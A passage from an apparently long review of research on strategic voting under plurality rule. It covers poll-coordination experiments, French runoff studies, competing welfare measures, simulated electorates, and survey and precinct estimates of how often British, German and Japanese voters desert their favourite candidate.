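|---|---|---|---|
| 4 voters | $1.60 | $1.20 | $0.30 |
| 4 voters | $1.20 | $1.60 | $0.30 |
| 6 voters | $0.60 | $0.60 | $1.90 |
| Total | $14.80 | $14.80 | $13.80 |

If everyone votes sincerely, Blue wins with six votes, against four each for Orange and Green, but Blue would lose a two-way vote to either. The eight voters who dislike Blue can defeat it if they agree on a candidate. They all know the payments, but the payments give them no reason to choose Orange over Green.

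Without some other signal, they usually fail. *Majority Requirements and Minority Representation* (Morton and Rietz, 2007) reports a similar session in which the researchers reshuffled the groups after every election and held no polls. Blue won 38 of 48 elections outright and tied for first in eight more.

Forsythe and colleagues kept each group together for eight elections so voters could learn from earlier results. In another session, they also held a poll before each election.

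| What voters could learn from | Elections won by Blue |
|---|---|
| Neither polls nor earlier results in the same group | 88% |
| Earlier results | 26% |
| Earlier results and polls | 20% |

A two-way tie counts as half a win. The six-point difference that polls made is not statistically reliable, because each condition used only one set of 28 students. The much larger difference between having a shared history and having none is harder to attribute to chance, although it comes from comparing separate sessions.

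The polls worked by showing the majority which of its two candidates, Orange or Green, was ahead. One led the other in 44 of the 48 polls, and the leader won or tied for first place in 41 of those elections. Orange and Green were level in the other four polls, and Blue then won three of those elections and tied for first place in the fourth. This is the three-candidate equilibrium of election five, in which neither half of the majority has a reason to switch to the other half's candidate.

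These results support Quinn's view that voters use polls to coordinate, and that coordinating can prevent a bad result. They do not show that voters choose good frontrunners, because Orange and Green are equally good. Even frontrunners picked at random would have kept Blue from winning, since Blue loses to either of the others. Electing Orange or Green instead of Blue also raised the group's total payment by only a dollar, or about 7%.

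The polls also differed from those in Quinn's simulation, where voters answer honestly. The eight majority voters named their favourite in 62% of their poll answers and their second choice in 31%. Blue's supporters left the answer blank or named another candidate 32% of the time. This supports Smith's point that strategic voters may report how they intend to vote instead of whom they like best. Such answers can make a poll a better forecast but a worse guide to which candidates deserve to be frontrunners.

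Arbitrary events can also have lasting effects. In three of the six groups without polls, one of the majority candidates, Orange or Green, took the lead in an early round and won every later election. The two were equally good, so which one won was a matter of chance. Two of the six groups with polls took turns electing Orange and Green, which was fairer.

Campaign spending, like a poll, can show voters who is likely to win. Rietz, Myerson and Weber, in *Campaign Finance Levels as Coordinating Signals in Three-Way, Experimental Elections*, found that it helped majority voters unite to defeat a candidate who would lose to either rival head-to-head. The benefits of coordination exceeded the cost of the campaigns. Smith is therefore right that money can make a candidate a frontrunner, but this is not always harmful. Almost any public signal is better than none when the main danger is a split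 majority.

Voters may not need to know one another's preferences at the start. Granić (2016), in *The problem of the divided majority*, ran repeated elections in which some voters knew how preferences were distributed and others had no information about them. Once voters had enough experience, the candidate who would lose every two-way vote won few elections, with or without this information.

### Close finishes in French elections

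Voters can learn who can win from a first round of voting instead of a poll. When Morton and Rietz added a runoff to their elections, Blue won only 9 of 48, because majority voters could see from the first round which of their candidates to support. French parliamentary and local elections also have two rounds, usually a week apart, and more than two candidates can qualify for the second. The candidate with the most votes in the second round wins, so voters often face the same choice as in a first-past-the-post election, but with recent, public information about each candidate's support.

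Granzier, Pons and Tricaud (2019), in *Coordination and Bandwagon Effects*, studied 22,557 of these races between 1958 and 2017. To separate the effect of a candidate's rank from the effect of popularity, they used a regression discontinuity design, comparing candidates who received almost the same share of the first-round vote but finished one place apart. At the limit, where the two shares are equal, rank is unrelated to support, so any difference in what happens next must come from the rank itself.

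| First-round rank | Chance of winning for the lower-ranked candidate | Added by the higher rank |
|---|---|---|
| First instead of second | 45.8% | 5.8 points |
| Second instead of third | 4.8% | 9.9 points |
| Third instead of fourth | 0.5% | 2.2 points |

The comparison between second and third place is closest to the problem Orange and Green supporters face. Finishing second instead of third roughly triples a candidate's chance of winning, even though the two candidates are equally popular.

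Some of this effect comes from candidates who qualify for the second round but withdraw. About 43% of qualifiers who narrowly finished third withdrew, compared with 19% of those who narrowly finished second. The candidates who stay may differ from those who withdraw, so the researchers could only calculate a range for the effect on voters. Among candidates who stayed, finishing second instead of third added between 4.0 and 14.7 percentage points to their second-round vote share.

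The pattern fits strategic coordination. When the second and third candidates belonged to the same political camp, finishing second raised the chance of winning by 22.3 points, compared with 4.1 points when they belonged to different camps. Finishing first instead of second also mattered more when the third candidate was a serious threat. It raised the chance of winning by 5.3 points across all races where a third candidate qualified, but by 15 points in those where the third candidate was less than 2.5 points behind the second.

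However, coordination cannot explain the whole effect. In races where only two candidates qualified, voters had no third candidate to unite against and so no strategic reason to abandon their favourite. The candidate who had narrowly finished first was still 5.9 percentage points more likely to win. Among candidates who stayed in the race, finishing first added between 1.0 and 1.9 points to the vote share. Granzier and colleagues attribute this mainly to a bandwagon effect, in which some people like to vote for a winner. They found no sign that newspapers covered the higher-ranked candidate more often or more favourably. Bandwagon votes help whoever is already ahead and do not correct vote-splitting.

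The effects also appear outside France. In 4,075 races from 19 other countries with two-round elections, finishing first instead of second in the first round raised the chance of winning by 7.6 percentage points, and finishing second instead of third raised it by 15.8 points.

Smith can cite these results as evidence that voters respond to arbitrary signals, since a few first-round votes can decide which of two equally popular candidates becomes a frontrunner. But an arbitrary choice probably does the least harm when the candidates are equally popular. A few votes can move a candidate from third place to second, but they cannot make a frontrunner of someone with hardly any support. The French evidence is much closer to Quinn's polls with random errors than to Smith's random frontrunners, because most polling mistakes also involve candidates with similar support.

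The first round is also a fairly independent measure of support, because voters have little local polling to follow. Polls of individual districts are very rare before French parliamentary elections and do not exist for local ones. First-round voters may still vote strategically based on party labels or earlier results, in which case the first-round ranking would reflect existing beliefs about who can win.

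Election results affect later elections. *Coordination and Incumbency Advantage in Multi-Party Systems*, which also uses French two-round elections, found that candidates who narrowly won were 25 percentage points more likely to win the next election than those who narrowly lost. Some of this advantage comes from holding office, and winners who stood again also ran more personal campaigns. But they also faced fewer rivals from their own side, because parties united behind the incumbent more effectively than the losing side united behind a challenger. Candidates who narrowly qualified for a runoff also attracted new voters in later elections, even though they had not necessarily won the runoff. A few votes in one election can therefore help decide the frontrunners in the next.

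## How the welfare measure and the simulated electorate change the answer

Researchers can program strategic voters the same way, give them equally accurate polls, and still reach opposite conclusions about whether strategic voting helps, because the result also depends on how they score the winner and on the mix of elections their simulated electorate produces.

### When the measures disagree

In this seventh invented election, strategic voting brings a small improvement.

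| Election seven | P | Q | W |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 voters | 1 | 0.7 | 0 |
| 35 voters | 0.6 | 1 | 0 |
| 25 voters | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Total utility | 71 | 75.5 | 25 |

If everyone votes sincerely, P wins with 40 votes. When an accurate poll shows P and Q in front, W's supporters follow the frontrunner rule and switch to Q, who wins by 60 to 40, and total utility rises by 4.5. In election three, voters follow the same rule with an equally accurate poll, but R wins instead of S, the best candidate, and total utility falls by 36.

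Suppose that 80% of elections are like election seven and 20% are like election three.

| | Sincere voting | Strategic voting |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian efficiency | 20% | 80% |
| Elections won by the Condorcet winner | 0% | 100% |
| Borda welfare | 58.5% | 65.3% |
| Bayesian regret | 3.6 | 7.2 |
| VSE | 83% | 66% |

Borda welfare uses only rankings. With three candidates, the winner gets two points from each voter who ranks them first and one from each who ranks them second, and the total becomes a percentage of the maximum. (Voters who are indifferent between two candidates split the points.)

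In this example, strategic voting quadruples utilitarian efficiency but doubles regret. Utilitarian efficiency counts a repair worth 4.5 the same as damage worth 36. The two measures give opposite results whenever elections like election three make up more than a ninth but less than half of all elections.

Such disagreements may be uncommon in practice. In *Statistical Evaluation of Voting Rules*, Green-Armytage, Tideman and Cosman (2015) simulated 54 voting rules and recorded both how often the best candidate won and how much of the available utility the winner provided. The two measures gave such similar results that the paper reports only the first. But all the simulated voters were sincere, so the measures may not agree as closely about the effects of strategic voting.

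In published work, the verdict has depended on whether welfare is measured by total utility or by how often the Condorcet winner is elected. *Welfare effects of strategic voting under scoring rules* notes that in Lehtinen's simulations, strategic voting raised utilitarian efficiency but made the Condorcet winner less likely to win. Election four shows why, since the strategic votes that elect X, the candidate with the highest total utility, also defeat Z, the Condorcet winner. The two measures also disagreed in a laboratory experiment by Bassi, in which groups of five people voted on four candidates and were paid according to who won. Plurality gave them higher total payments than approval voting or the Borda count, but elected the Condorcet winner less often.

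Laiho reviewed this literature in 2026 and found no accepted way to measure the welfare effects of strategic voting and no consensus on whether those effects are good or bad.

### Welfare inferred from rankings

Borda welfare gives every step in a ranking equal weight. In election three, 55 voters slightly prefer R to S, while the other 45 strongly prefer S. Replacing S with R lowers utility by 36% of its maximum but lowers the Borda score by only about 6% of its maximum. In election seven, the gain is 4.5% in utility and 10% in Borda score. A researcher who had only the rankings would therefore conclude that strategic voting helped in the 80–20 mix, although it lowered average utility.

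The best-known study to rely on rankings is *Welfare effects of strategic voting under scoring rules*, in which Ianovski and colleagues tested 15 rules that award points by rank, including plurality. Most of their simulations had ten voters and between three and 100 candidates. One voter knew everyone else's preferences and cast the ballot with the best result for themselves, while the others voted sincerely. The researchers measured Borda welfare and two alternatives that give more weight to unhappy voters. Rawls welfare is the score the winner gets from the voter who ranks them lowest, and Nash welfare is the geometric mean of all voters' scores.

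Ianovski and colleagues conclude that strategic voting almost always lowers welfare. Plurality was one of the few rules under which it consistently raised welfare, though even then plurality usually ranked last.

Plurality probably differs because it gives a lone strategist little power: they can only move one vote, usually from a favourite with no chance of winning to a candidate who is almost level with the leader. Under rules that penalise last places heavily, a strategist can rank a popular rival last and come close to vetoing them. In simulations based on judges' rankings at a skating event, where most judges agreed on the best skater, plurality protected that skater from a single dishonest judge, but rules with heavy last-place penalties did not, even with 100 judges.

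The researchers acknowledge that the design suits small panels of experts better than national elections. A single voter almost never decides a large election. The Rawls and Nash welfare measures, which are meant to protect unhappy voters, also become uninformative, because both give a candidate zero if even one voter ranks that candidate last. In a large electorate, almost every candidate is somebody's last choice and so scores zero on both.

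Some welfare measures cannot show any benefit from strategic voting. In *Bayesian Vote Manipulation* (2012), Lu and colleagues judge the winner by the voting rule's own score, calculated from the sincere voters' ballots. The candidate those voters would elect on their own has the highest score by definition, so strategic voting can never improve the result. Under plurality, this amounts to counting first preferences, as Brânzei and colleagues did. The measure also leaves out whatever the strategic voters gain. Even so, under the Borda count, with preferences modelled on Irish election data, the losses never exceeded 5%, because a group of strategists can usually elect only a candidate whom many other voters already like.

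### Near-ties and strong centrists

In an impartial culture, the candidates' total utilities differ only by chance, and the difference per voter shrinks as the electorate grows. With five candidates, a million voters and utilities drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the best candidate's utility per voter is only about 0.0003 higher than a random candidate's.

VSE divides one tiny number by another, so it doesn't show how little is at stake. In an electorate like this, the rise from 40% to 77% in the previous section's calculation is worth about 0.0001 per voter. Green-Armytage and colleagues reject the impartial culture as unrealistic because it gives all candidates nearly equal vote shares in large elections, which rarely happens in real ones.

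Spatial models have the opposite bias, since they favour candidates near the centre. Suppose voters' positions are symmetric around a central point. If a line is drawn halfway between any two candidates, the centre lies on the side of the candidate nearer to it, and so do more than half of the voters. The candidate nearest the centre therefore beats every other candidate, and there can be no majority cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

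If voters are also spread evenly in every direction, the candidate nearest the centre has the highest total utility as well. Strategic voting guided by an accurate poll then cannot lower welfare in a large electorate, because the sincere winner is always one of the frontrunners and can lose only to a candidate nearer the centre. A researcher who chooses such a model therefore excludes elections like election three.

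*In Silico Voting Experiments* (Laslier, 2010) measured how much the electorate affects the chance that a Condorcet winner exists when there are 11 voters.

| Electorate | 3 candidates | 5 candidates | 15 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial, one issue | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Spatial, two issues | 99% | 97% | 83% |
| Impartial culture | 92% | 75% | 45% |
| Dividing a fixed sum | 83% | 50% | 3% |

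In the one-issue electorates, which always have a Condorcet winner, sincere plurality elected that candidate 74% of the time with three candidates, 53% with five and 31% with 15. Strategic voting could therefore correct a larger share of results when more candidates stand.

In the last row of the table, each candidate proposes a way to divide a fixed sum among the voters, who care only about their own share. If utility equals money received, every candidate has the same total utility, so regret and VSE cannot distinguish between them. Laslier compared the winners by inequality instead, using the Gini index, which is 0 when everyone gets the same and approaches 1 when one person gets everything. With 15 candidates, sincere plurality chose divisions with an average index of 0.54, compared with 0.42 for a random choice and 0.26 for a rule that elects the candidate with the most two-way victories.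 A candidate can win a plurality election by promising a lot to a few voters and almost nothing to the rest.

Laslier simulated strategic voting under approval voting and the Borda count but chose not to under plurality, expecting a simulation to reveal little because the result depends so heavily on the poll from which voters start.

### Six types of election

Wolk and colleagues chose Quinn's clustered electorates as a compromise between an impartial culture, which produces too many majority cycles, and the usual spatial model, which produces too few. Clusters make the electorate lopsided, so the candidate nearest the centre can lose a two-way vote to someone closer to a large cluster. The drawback is that the model is complex, with several settings that a researcher must choose without much evidence.

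In the 2017 simulation, Quinn sorted the elections into six types, which make it easier to see where strategic voting matters. The types are based on how the Condorcet winner would fare in a sincere plurality election among the three candidates who do best in two-way votes. The last column of the table follows from the frontrunner rule and assumes an accurate poll.

| Type | Share of elections | Sincere result for the Condorcet winner | Likely effect of strategic voting |
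|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | almost 50% | Wins the full election | No change |
| Spoiler | 9% | Loses the full election but would win among the top three | Elects the Condorcet winner |
| Centre squeeze | 9% | Third among the top three | Elects the majority's choice between the other two |
| Chicken dilemma | 7% | Second, behind the weakest of the three | Elects the Condorcet winner |
| Other | 25% | Second, behind the next strongest | Elects the Condorcet winner |
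| Condorcet cycle | 2% | There is no Condorcet winner | Could go either way |

(The shares are rounded and add up to slightly more than 100%.)

Strategic voting could raise the share of elections won by the Condorcet winner from almost half to about nine in ten. The real figure must be lower, because polls contain errors and minor candidates in a six-candidate race can push the Condorcet winner out of the top two.

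In the earlier examples, election one is a centre squeeze in which strategic voting raises total utility without electing the Condorcet winner. Election two is an easy election.

A chicken dilemma arises when a majority splits between two strong candidates and lets a weaker one win. Supporters of each may refuse to switch, hoping that the other side will give way. Simulated voters who follow the frontrunner rule never hold out like this, so Quinn warns that these elections may be harder in real life than in the simulation.

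Elections three and seven both belong to the "other" type. The candidates finish in the same order in both, and the same majorities form in the two-way votes, yet strategic voting loses 36 points in one and gains 4.5 in the other. So for the quarter of Quinn's elections in this type, the type alone does not determine whether strategic voting raises total utility.

Quinn argues that changing the model's settings mainly changes how common each type of election is, and has less effect on what happens within each type. Someone who thinks centre squeezes are more common in real politics can therefore give them more weight without rerunning the simulation. The shares do vary, and Quinn reports that majority cycles usually occur in 5% to 15% of elections under this model, well above the 2% in the published results.

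### Can invented utilities support any conclusion?

A critic can object that researchers invent the utilities and could get whatever result they want. The 80–20 mix above shows how easily this can happen. Green-Armytage and colleagues reply that to compare voting rules they need a realistic range of elections, not the true utilities in any particular one. Since nobody knows what the right range is, they generate electorates in six ways and look for results that hold across them.

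Two of the six use surveys in which people rated real politicians. The larger source, the German Politbarometer, supplied 126,637 three-candidate elections from 610 surveys between 1977 and 2008. Respondents had no obvious reason to misreport their opinions, but a rating of 3 may not mean the same thing to everyone.

Sincere plurality elected the candidate with the highest total rating in 90.3% of the German elections. Green-Armytage and colleagues did not simulate strategic plurality, but their results for instant-runoff voting (IRV) show what it could achieve. With three candidates, IRV eliminates the one with the fewest first preferences and elects the majority's choice between the other two. Plurality voters who follow the frontrunner rule and have an accurate poll elect the same person. IRV elected the highest-rated candidate in 94.5% of the elections, so strategic voting would prevent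 more than 40% of sincere plurality's mistakes. That is a gain of only about four percentage points, compared with 60 in Lehtinen's most favourable case, because sincere plurality already does well with these preferences.

The surveys also help show which simulated electorates are realistic. Across the 54 voting rules, utilitarian efficiency in the German data correlated at 0.95 with the figures from American surveys and at 0.99 with those from a spatial model with eight issues. The correlation was 0.84 for an impartial culture and only 0.59 for a spatial model with one issue. In one-issue models, only the two most extreme candidates can be anyone's last choice, which does not match how people rank real politicians.

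Meir and colleagues found similar results with real preferences when they applied their model to polls from the German elections of 1969, 1972 and 1976, in which voters ranked three parties. In the model, nearly all supporters of the third party switched to one of the leaders. This left the winner unchanged in two of the elections, and in the other it replaced the sincere winner with the Condorcet winner. Most of their other real data sets had a clear winner and little strategic voting. Their simulated gains also persisted when voters started from random votes instead of sincere ones, so the gains depend less on a sincere start than one might expect. However, when most voters belonged to a few blocs with identical rankings, strategic voting generally did not make the candidate with the highest Borda score more likely to win.

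Kavner and Xia proved their favourable 2021 result only for an impartial culture, and they left electorates based on real data for later work.

Finding the same result across different electorates also cannot justify an assumption that all the simulations share. For example, Smith generated utilities in six ways but used the same arbitrary frontrunners with each.

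## How many real voters vote strategically, and what it does to results

Most of the simulations compare an electorate in which everyone votes sincerely with one in which everyone votes strategically. Real electorates fall in between. In British general elections from 2005 to 2015, roughly a third of voters could expect a better result by voting for someone other than their favourite, and 39% of them did. A German study using a very different method puts the share who desert a hopeless favourite at about 35%. The best-known estimate for Japan is much higher, 63% to 85%, but it also counts people who consider who can win and then vote for their favourite anyway.

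### British voters and the gain from deserting

Eggers and Vivyan calculated the gain from a strategic vote for each of 24,923 respondents to the British Election Study. They took utilities from respondents' 0-to-10 ratings of the parties. To estimate pivot probabilities, they let each constituency's vote shares vary around the actual result by about the usual error in expert forecasts, so that a party expected to get 30% would typically get between 25% and 35%.

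Two constituencies from 2010 show why the calculation needs both the parties' standings and the strength of a voter's preferences. In Oxford West and Abingdon, the Conservatives narrowly beat the Liberal Democrats, with Labour far behind. Any Labour supporter who preferred one of the top two parties to the other stood to gain by switching to it. In Colne Valley the parties finished in the same order, but Labour was close behind the Liberal Democrats. A Labour supporter there who liked the Liberal Democrats almost as much as Labour should have switched to them, while one who liked them little more than the Conservatives should have stayed with Labour.

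| | Would gain by deserting | Would not gain |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 8,066 | 16,857 |
| Cast the best insincere vote | 3,124 | 586 |
| Share | 38.7% | 3.5% |

The 3,124 voters who deserted their first choice to their advantage make up 12.5% of the whole sample. Survey estimates of strategic voting are therefore about a third as large when calculated as a share of all voters as when calculated as a share of those with something to gain.

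Eggers and Vivyan subtract 3.5% from 38.7% to get what they call strategic responsiveness, about 35 points. It would be 100 if everyone always cast the vote with the best expected result, and zero if expected results had no bearing on how people voted. The measure ignores voters' reasons, so someone who switches on a friend's advice counts the same as someone who has studied the polls.

Responsiveness is probably somewhat higher than this, because party ratings only roughly show whom people want as their local MP. A Green supporter might rate the Greens highest but prefer a Labour MP, who could help put Labour in government. Such errors put some voters in the wrong column, which makes the two columns look more alike.

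The share who desert also rises steadily with the gain. Among the tenth of respondents with the most to gain, about half deserted.

### Germany's two votes

Survey studies rely on what people say about their preferences and their votes. *On the Extent of Strategic Voting* (Spenkuch, 2013) instead uses official results from German elections in which people cast two votes at the same time. The list vote goes to a party and largely determines its share of seats in parliament, so most people have good reason to choose the party they prefer. The candidate vote elects a local member by plurality rule, so supporters of a candidate with no realistic chance of winning have a reason to vote for someone else.

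If everyone voted sincerely, a precinct with 100 more list votes for a party would also have about 100 more votes for its candidate. Spenkuch found about 99 more for candidates who finished first or second, but only about 65 more for candidates with no chance, because the other 35 supporters deserted them. The study compares precincts within the same district, where voters face the same candidates, so a candidate's general popularity cannot explain the gap. It covers the 2005 and 2009 elections, including almost 89,000 precincts in 2009. Because nobody knows which candidates voters considered hopeless, Spenkuch tried more than 25 other definitions of a hopeless candidate, and the estimated share of supporters who deserted stayed between 28% and 41%.

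Spenkuch found that distant runners-up don't lose supporters, although they should if people leave weak candidates because they like to back a winner. Voters were about three times as likely to desert a weak candidate when an allied party's candidate was still in the race as when they had to choose between two parties they disliked.

Spenkuch's later article, *Expressive vs. strategic voters* (2018), tested the expected-gain model against the idea that people vote to express support for their favourite. Neither explained the main patterns in the German data, and voters did not divide neatly into sincere and strategic types. The British results point the same way, since desertion rates varied with how much voters had to gain, and a fixed group of strategists would desert at the same rate regardless.

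### Why the Japanese estimate is so much higher

Kawai and Watanabe (2013), in *Inferring Strategic Voting*, estimated that between 63.4% and 84.9% of Japanese voters were strategic, but that only 1.4% to 4.2% cast a "misaligned" vote, meaning a vote for someone other than their favourite. The wording doesn't make clear whether the second range is a share of all voters or of strategic voters, but the difference is slight. Most strategic voters still vote for their favourite because that candidate is already a frontrunner.

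An earlier draft, Kawai and Watanabe (2010), explains how election results can reveal strategic voters who vote sincerely. Two liberal towns with similar populations, one in a liberal district and the other in a conservative one, should produce similar results if everyone votes sincerely. If many voters are strategic, the town in the conservative district should give more votes to a centrist, because the liberal candidate has little chance there. Kawai and Watanabe estimated preferences from each municipality's demographics, then calculated how many strategic voters would explain the remaining differences between districts. They report ranges because a plurality election can have several equilibria, so the model does not predict a single result.

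The different definitions explain only part of the gap. If 63% to 85% of British voters deserted their favourite whenever they stood to gain, 21% to 27% of the electorate would desert, about twice the actual share. Part of the remaining difference probably comes from how the studies treat mistakes. Eggers and Vivyan use the objective chances, so a voter who wrongly believes that a hopeless favourite can win counts as unresponsive. Kawai and Watanabe allow strategic voters' beliefs to be less accurate, so the same voter can count as strategic.

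| | Britain | Germany | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desert their favourite, as a share of all voters | 12.5% | | 1.4–4.2% |
| Desert when they would gain, or when their favourite is hopeless | 38.7% | about 35% | |
| Take account of who can win, however they then vote | | | 63.4–84.9% |

The British figure in the first row counts only voters who stood to gain. Older surveys in several countries put the share who vote for someone other than their favourite between 3% and 17%. Spenkuch cites work by Alvarez and Nagler showing that estimates can differ by a factor of seven depending on the survey's design, including how its questions are worded. Surveys may also miss strategic voters who tell interviewers that they prefer the party they voted for.

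### Which simulated electorate this resembles

Real voters are much better at identifying the frontrunners than Smith's simulated voters. According to Eggers and Vivyan, British forecasts are rarely wrong about which parties are competitive in a constituency, even when they are wrong about the winner. Of the 598 candidates in the German data whose party got the most list votes in their district, 557 won and only two finished below second place. Frontrunners are therefore usually candidates with a good deal of real support, as in Quinn's simulation.

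The evidence also supports Lehtinen's assumption that voters are more willing to desert their first choice when they like their second. Spenkuch's comparison of allied and disliked parties supports this most clearly. The British pattern fits too, although the gain from deserting depends on how close the race is as well as how strong the voter's preference is.

Most people who would gain by deserting their favourite candidate still vote for that candidate, so the fully strategic electorates of Quinn and Lehtinen are unrealistic. Applying the British rate of 38.7% to the invented elections shows how much this affects the results.

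| | Everyone sincere | 38.7% of those with a reason to desert do so | Everyone follows the frontrunner rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Election one | C wins, 40 to 35 | A wins, 45 to 40 | A wins, 60 to 40 |
| Election two, with M wrongly ruled out | M wins, 45 to 30 | L wins, 47 to 28 | L wins, 75 to 25 |
| Election three | S wins, 45 to 35 | S wins, 45 to 43 | R wins, 55 to 45 |

In election one, ten of B's 25 supporters are enough to stop C. In election three, eight of T's 20 supporters are too few to defeat S, the best candidate. Partial strategic voting therefore improves the result of election one without harming that of election three. Assuming the same rate in both elections probably understates the contrast, because B's supporters like A almost as much as B, while T's supporters barely care whether R or S wins.

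L still wins election two, but M now finishes second with 28 votes, ahead of R with 25. Voters can see from the sincere votes that M was a serious candidate, so they have a reason to correct their mistake next time.

### Which voters are more strategic

If some groups are better than others at voting strategically, their preferences have more influence on who wins. Eggers and Vivyan found clear differences in strategic voting by age and income.

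| | Deserted when they would gain | Strategic responsiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 32% | 28 points |
| 30 to 59 | 39% | 36 points |
| 60 and over | 41% | 38 points |
| Low income | 37% | 33 points |
| Middle income | 37% | 34 points |
| High income | 43% | 40 points |

Education made little difference. Women were slightly more responsive than men, and people who preferred Labour to the Conservatives were slightly more responsive than those who preferred the Conservatives to Labour (37 points compared with 34).

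Only about a third of voters have a reason to desert their first choice, so the ten-point gap between the youngest and oldest groups means that young people waste about three more votes per 100 voters. Turnout matters far more, since the gap between young and old in 2015 was about 34 points, roughly ten times as large. Between poor and rich, strategic voting accounts for a difference of about two votes per 100 and turnout for 14. These differences add to each other, because older and richer people are more likely both to vote and to use their votes effectively.

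The age gap shrank considerably when Eggers and Vivyan took account of whether people thought a vote for a small party was wasted. It hardly changed when they took account of how well informed people were, so it does not seem to come from ignorance. Younger voters may enjoy supporting their favourite party more than older voters do, or they may be giving up influence over this election to help a party grow before the next one, which would be strategic voting over a longer period than any of the simulations cover.

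In Germany, the age gap is similar but the income pattern is reversed. Spenkuch estimates that the share of strategic voters is about 24 percentage points lower among people under 30, though the estimate is imprecise. The share was also almost six points lower in a fairly rich town than in a fairly poor one. Because this compares towns, richer people within a town may still be more strategic than their neighbours.

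Voters seem to learn to vote strategically with experience. In December 1990, shortly after reunification, the rate of strategic voting was nearly 16 points lower in the east of Germany than in the west, where people had used much the same system since 1953. By 2005 the gap had disappeared.

These differences are small compared with those in the most harmful simulations. Quinn's one-sided electorates and the one Lehtinen called a catastrophe both require some candidates' supporters to be entirely strategic and others entirely sincere. The gap between Labour and Conservative sympathisers in Britain is only three points.

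### Newer evidence from presidential elections

The Japanese, German and British studies cover no election after 2015, so they do not show how much tactical voting there was in Britain in 2024 or Canada in 2025. The share of voters who would gain by deserting their first choice depends on how many parties are competitive and where, and it can change quickly when a new party grows. The share of those voters who actually desert may be more stable, since the British and German figures are so similar.

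In the broadest recent comparison, which covers presidential elections, strategic desertion was no less common in the first round of a runoff than under plurality, and if anything more common. Supporters of runoffs often argue that people can vote sincerely in the first round, whereas plurality forces them to vote strategically. The comparison comes from Aguirre Fernández (2025), *Is there more strategic voting under plurality or majority runoff?*, in the *International Political Science Review*, and uses surveys from around the world. The 2023 conference version covers 74,063 respondents in 51 presidential elections, held in 20 countries between 1988 and 2021.

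This comparison is between countries, which may also differ in how many weak candidates stand and how much voters know about them. But the result agrees with *Runoff Elections in the Laboratory* (Bouton, Gallego and colleagues, 2019), which found strong coordination under both rules in laboratory elections.

### How many seats change hands

A small share of strategic votes can change many results when races are close. In a 2010 draft paper, Kawai and Watanabe estimated that 2.4% to 5.5% of Japanese voters voted for someone other than their favourite candidate. If everyone had voted for their favourite, one party would have won 17 to 40 more of the 175 seats in the study, and another would have won 20 to 45 fewer.

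Spenkuch estimates that strategic voting changed the winner in about one in ten German districts, but the national effect was smaller because many changes cancelled out. In 2009, 83% of Free Democrat supporters who deserted their candidate chose a Christian Democrat, and 72% of Green supporters who deserted theirs chose a Social Democrat, so both large parties gained. If plurality races in the 299 districts had decided every seat that year, strategic voting would have changed the five main parties' seat shares by an average of 2.4 percentage points. In 2005, no party's share would have changed by more than 1.3 points.

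A shift of votes to an allied party is consistent with strategic voting repairing vote-splitting. But neither study compares how much voters liked the old and new winners, so it is unclear from the number of changed seats whether voters were better off.

### When a third candidate stays in the race

The second rounds of French elections provide the most direct evidence of the harm sincere voting does. The top two candidates from the first round always qualify, and a third qualifies only with votes from more than 12.5% of registered voters. *Expressive Voting and Its Cost* (Pons and Tricaud, 2018) uses this threshold to compare second rounds that had two candidates with similar ones that had three.

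Like Granzier and colleagues, Pons and Tricaud used a regression discontinuity design. They compared races in which the third candidate finished just above the qualifying threshold with races in which the third candidate finished just below it. A simpler comparison would mislead because places where a third candidate is popular differ from places where none comes close to qualifying. Their 2017 working paper covers 7,257 races from eight parliamentary elections between 1978 and 2012 and two local elections in 2011 and 2015.

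About half of the third candidates who qualify withdraw, often under agreements between parties. Just above the threshold, a third candidate took part in about 55% of second rounds, compared with none just below it. To estimate the effect of a third candidate standing, the researchers therefore divide the difference in results between these two sets of races by 0.55. For example, if a third candidate narrowly qualifying lowered another candidate's chance of winning by 11 percentage points, standing would lower it by 11 ÷ 0.55 = 20 points.

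For every 100 registered voters, a third candidate's presence added 7.2 votes to the total cast for all candidates and took 6.0 from the top two, so the third candidate received 13.2. Between 27% and 55% of these votes came from people who would otherwise have stayed at home or spoiled their ballots, and the rest came from people who would have voted for one of the top two. A later summary, IPP's *Expressive voting and its consequences*, puts the top two's loss at 6.9 points.

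To find out whom these voters hurt, Pons and Tricaud looked at races between three candidates from different political camps, where the third stood to the left or right of both others. A common case is a far-right candidate facing a conservative and a left-winger. The researchers also required the third candidate's camp to have fewer first-round votes than either rival camp, so that the candidate had little hope of winning.

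In these races, the candidate closer to the third lost 5.2 votes per 100 registered voters, and the more distant one lost 1.9, a difference of 3.3. Only about 55 in every 100 registered voters cast a valid vote, so this difference is enough to defeat a candidate who would have won a two-way race by up to about six percentage points.

Without a third candidate, the closest candidate won about 66% of the time. The third candidate's presence lowered that share by 19.2 percentage points, so it changed the winner in about one race in five. The estimate is imprecise, with a confidence interval of about 2 to 37 points. Three other versions of the calculation gave estimates between 10 and 21 points, and the lowest was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The closest candidate's loss of votes is much more certain than the exact number of defeats.

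The figure also applies only when a third candidate stays in, which happened in 453 of the 7,257 races. If the third candidate's presence changed the winner in one in five of those, sincere voting would have changed about 1% of all results. French parties keep the number of such races down by withdrawing candidates before the second round. In a single-round election, they would have to agree on withdrawals without first-round results to guide them.

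The candidate ideologically closest to the third lost almost as many votes (4.6 per 100 registered voters) even when the third candidate's camp had trailed both rivals by at least ten points in the first round, so hopes of winning probably explain little of the loss. The third candidate's supporters were no more willing to desert when the top two were nearly level, although their votes were then more likely to decide the result. Pons and Tricaud conclude that many people value voting for their favourite more than preventing the victory of the candidate they like least.

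Strategic voters can also fail because they overestimate how many others will join them. Pons and Tricaud show this in a model where supporters of the third candidate agree that just enough of them should switch. The same can happen in election three, where R trails S by 45 to 35 and needs ten of T's 20 supporters to switch to draw level. If a quarter of those ten vote for T regardless, R gains only seven or eight votes and still loses.

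The defeated candidate in the French races was probably the Condorcet winner, which means that sincere voting elected the wrong candidate by the majority standard. The defeated candidate would have beaten the more distant rival in a two-way race. Compared with the third candidate, he or she had more first-round support and was better placed to attract the distant rival's voters.

Votes do not show how much people cared, so election results alone do not show the effect on total utility. In election three, sincere votes for T defeat R, the candidate closest to T, who would have beaten S without T in the race. This is the effect that Pons and Tricaud measure. In election seven, sincere votes for W defeat Q in the same way. Both elections would count in the French data as defeats caused by a third candidate, but total utility is 36 points higher with S than with R, and 4.5 points lower with P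 than with Q.

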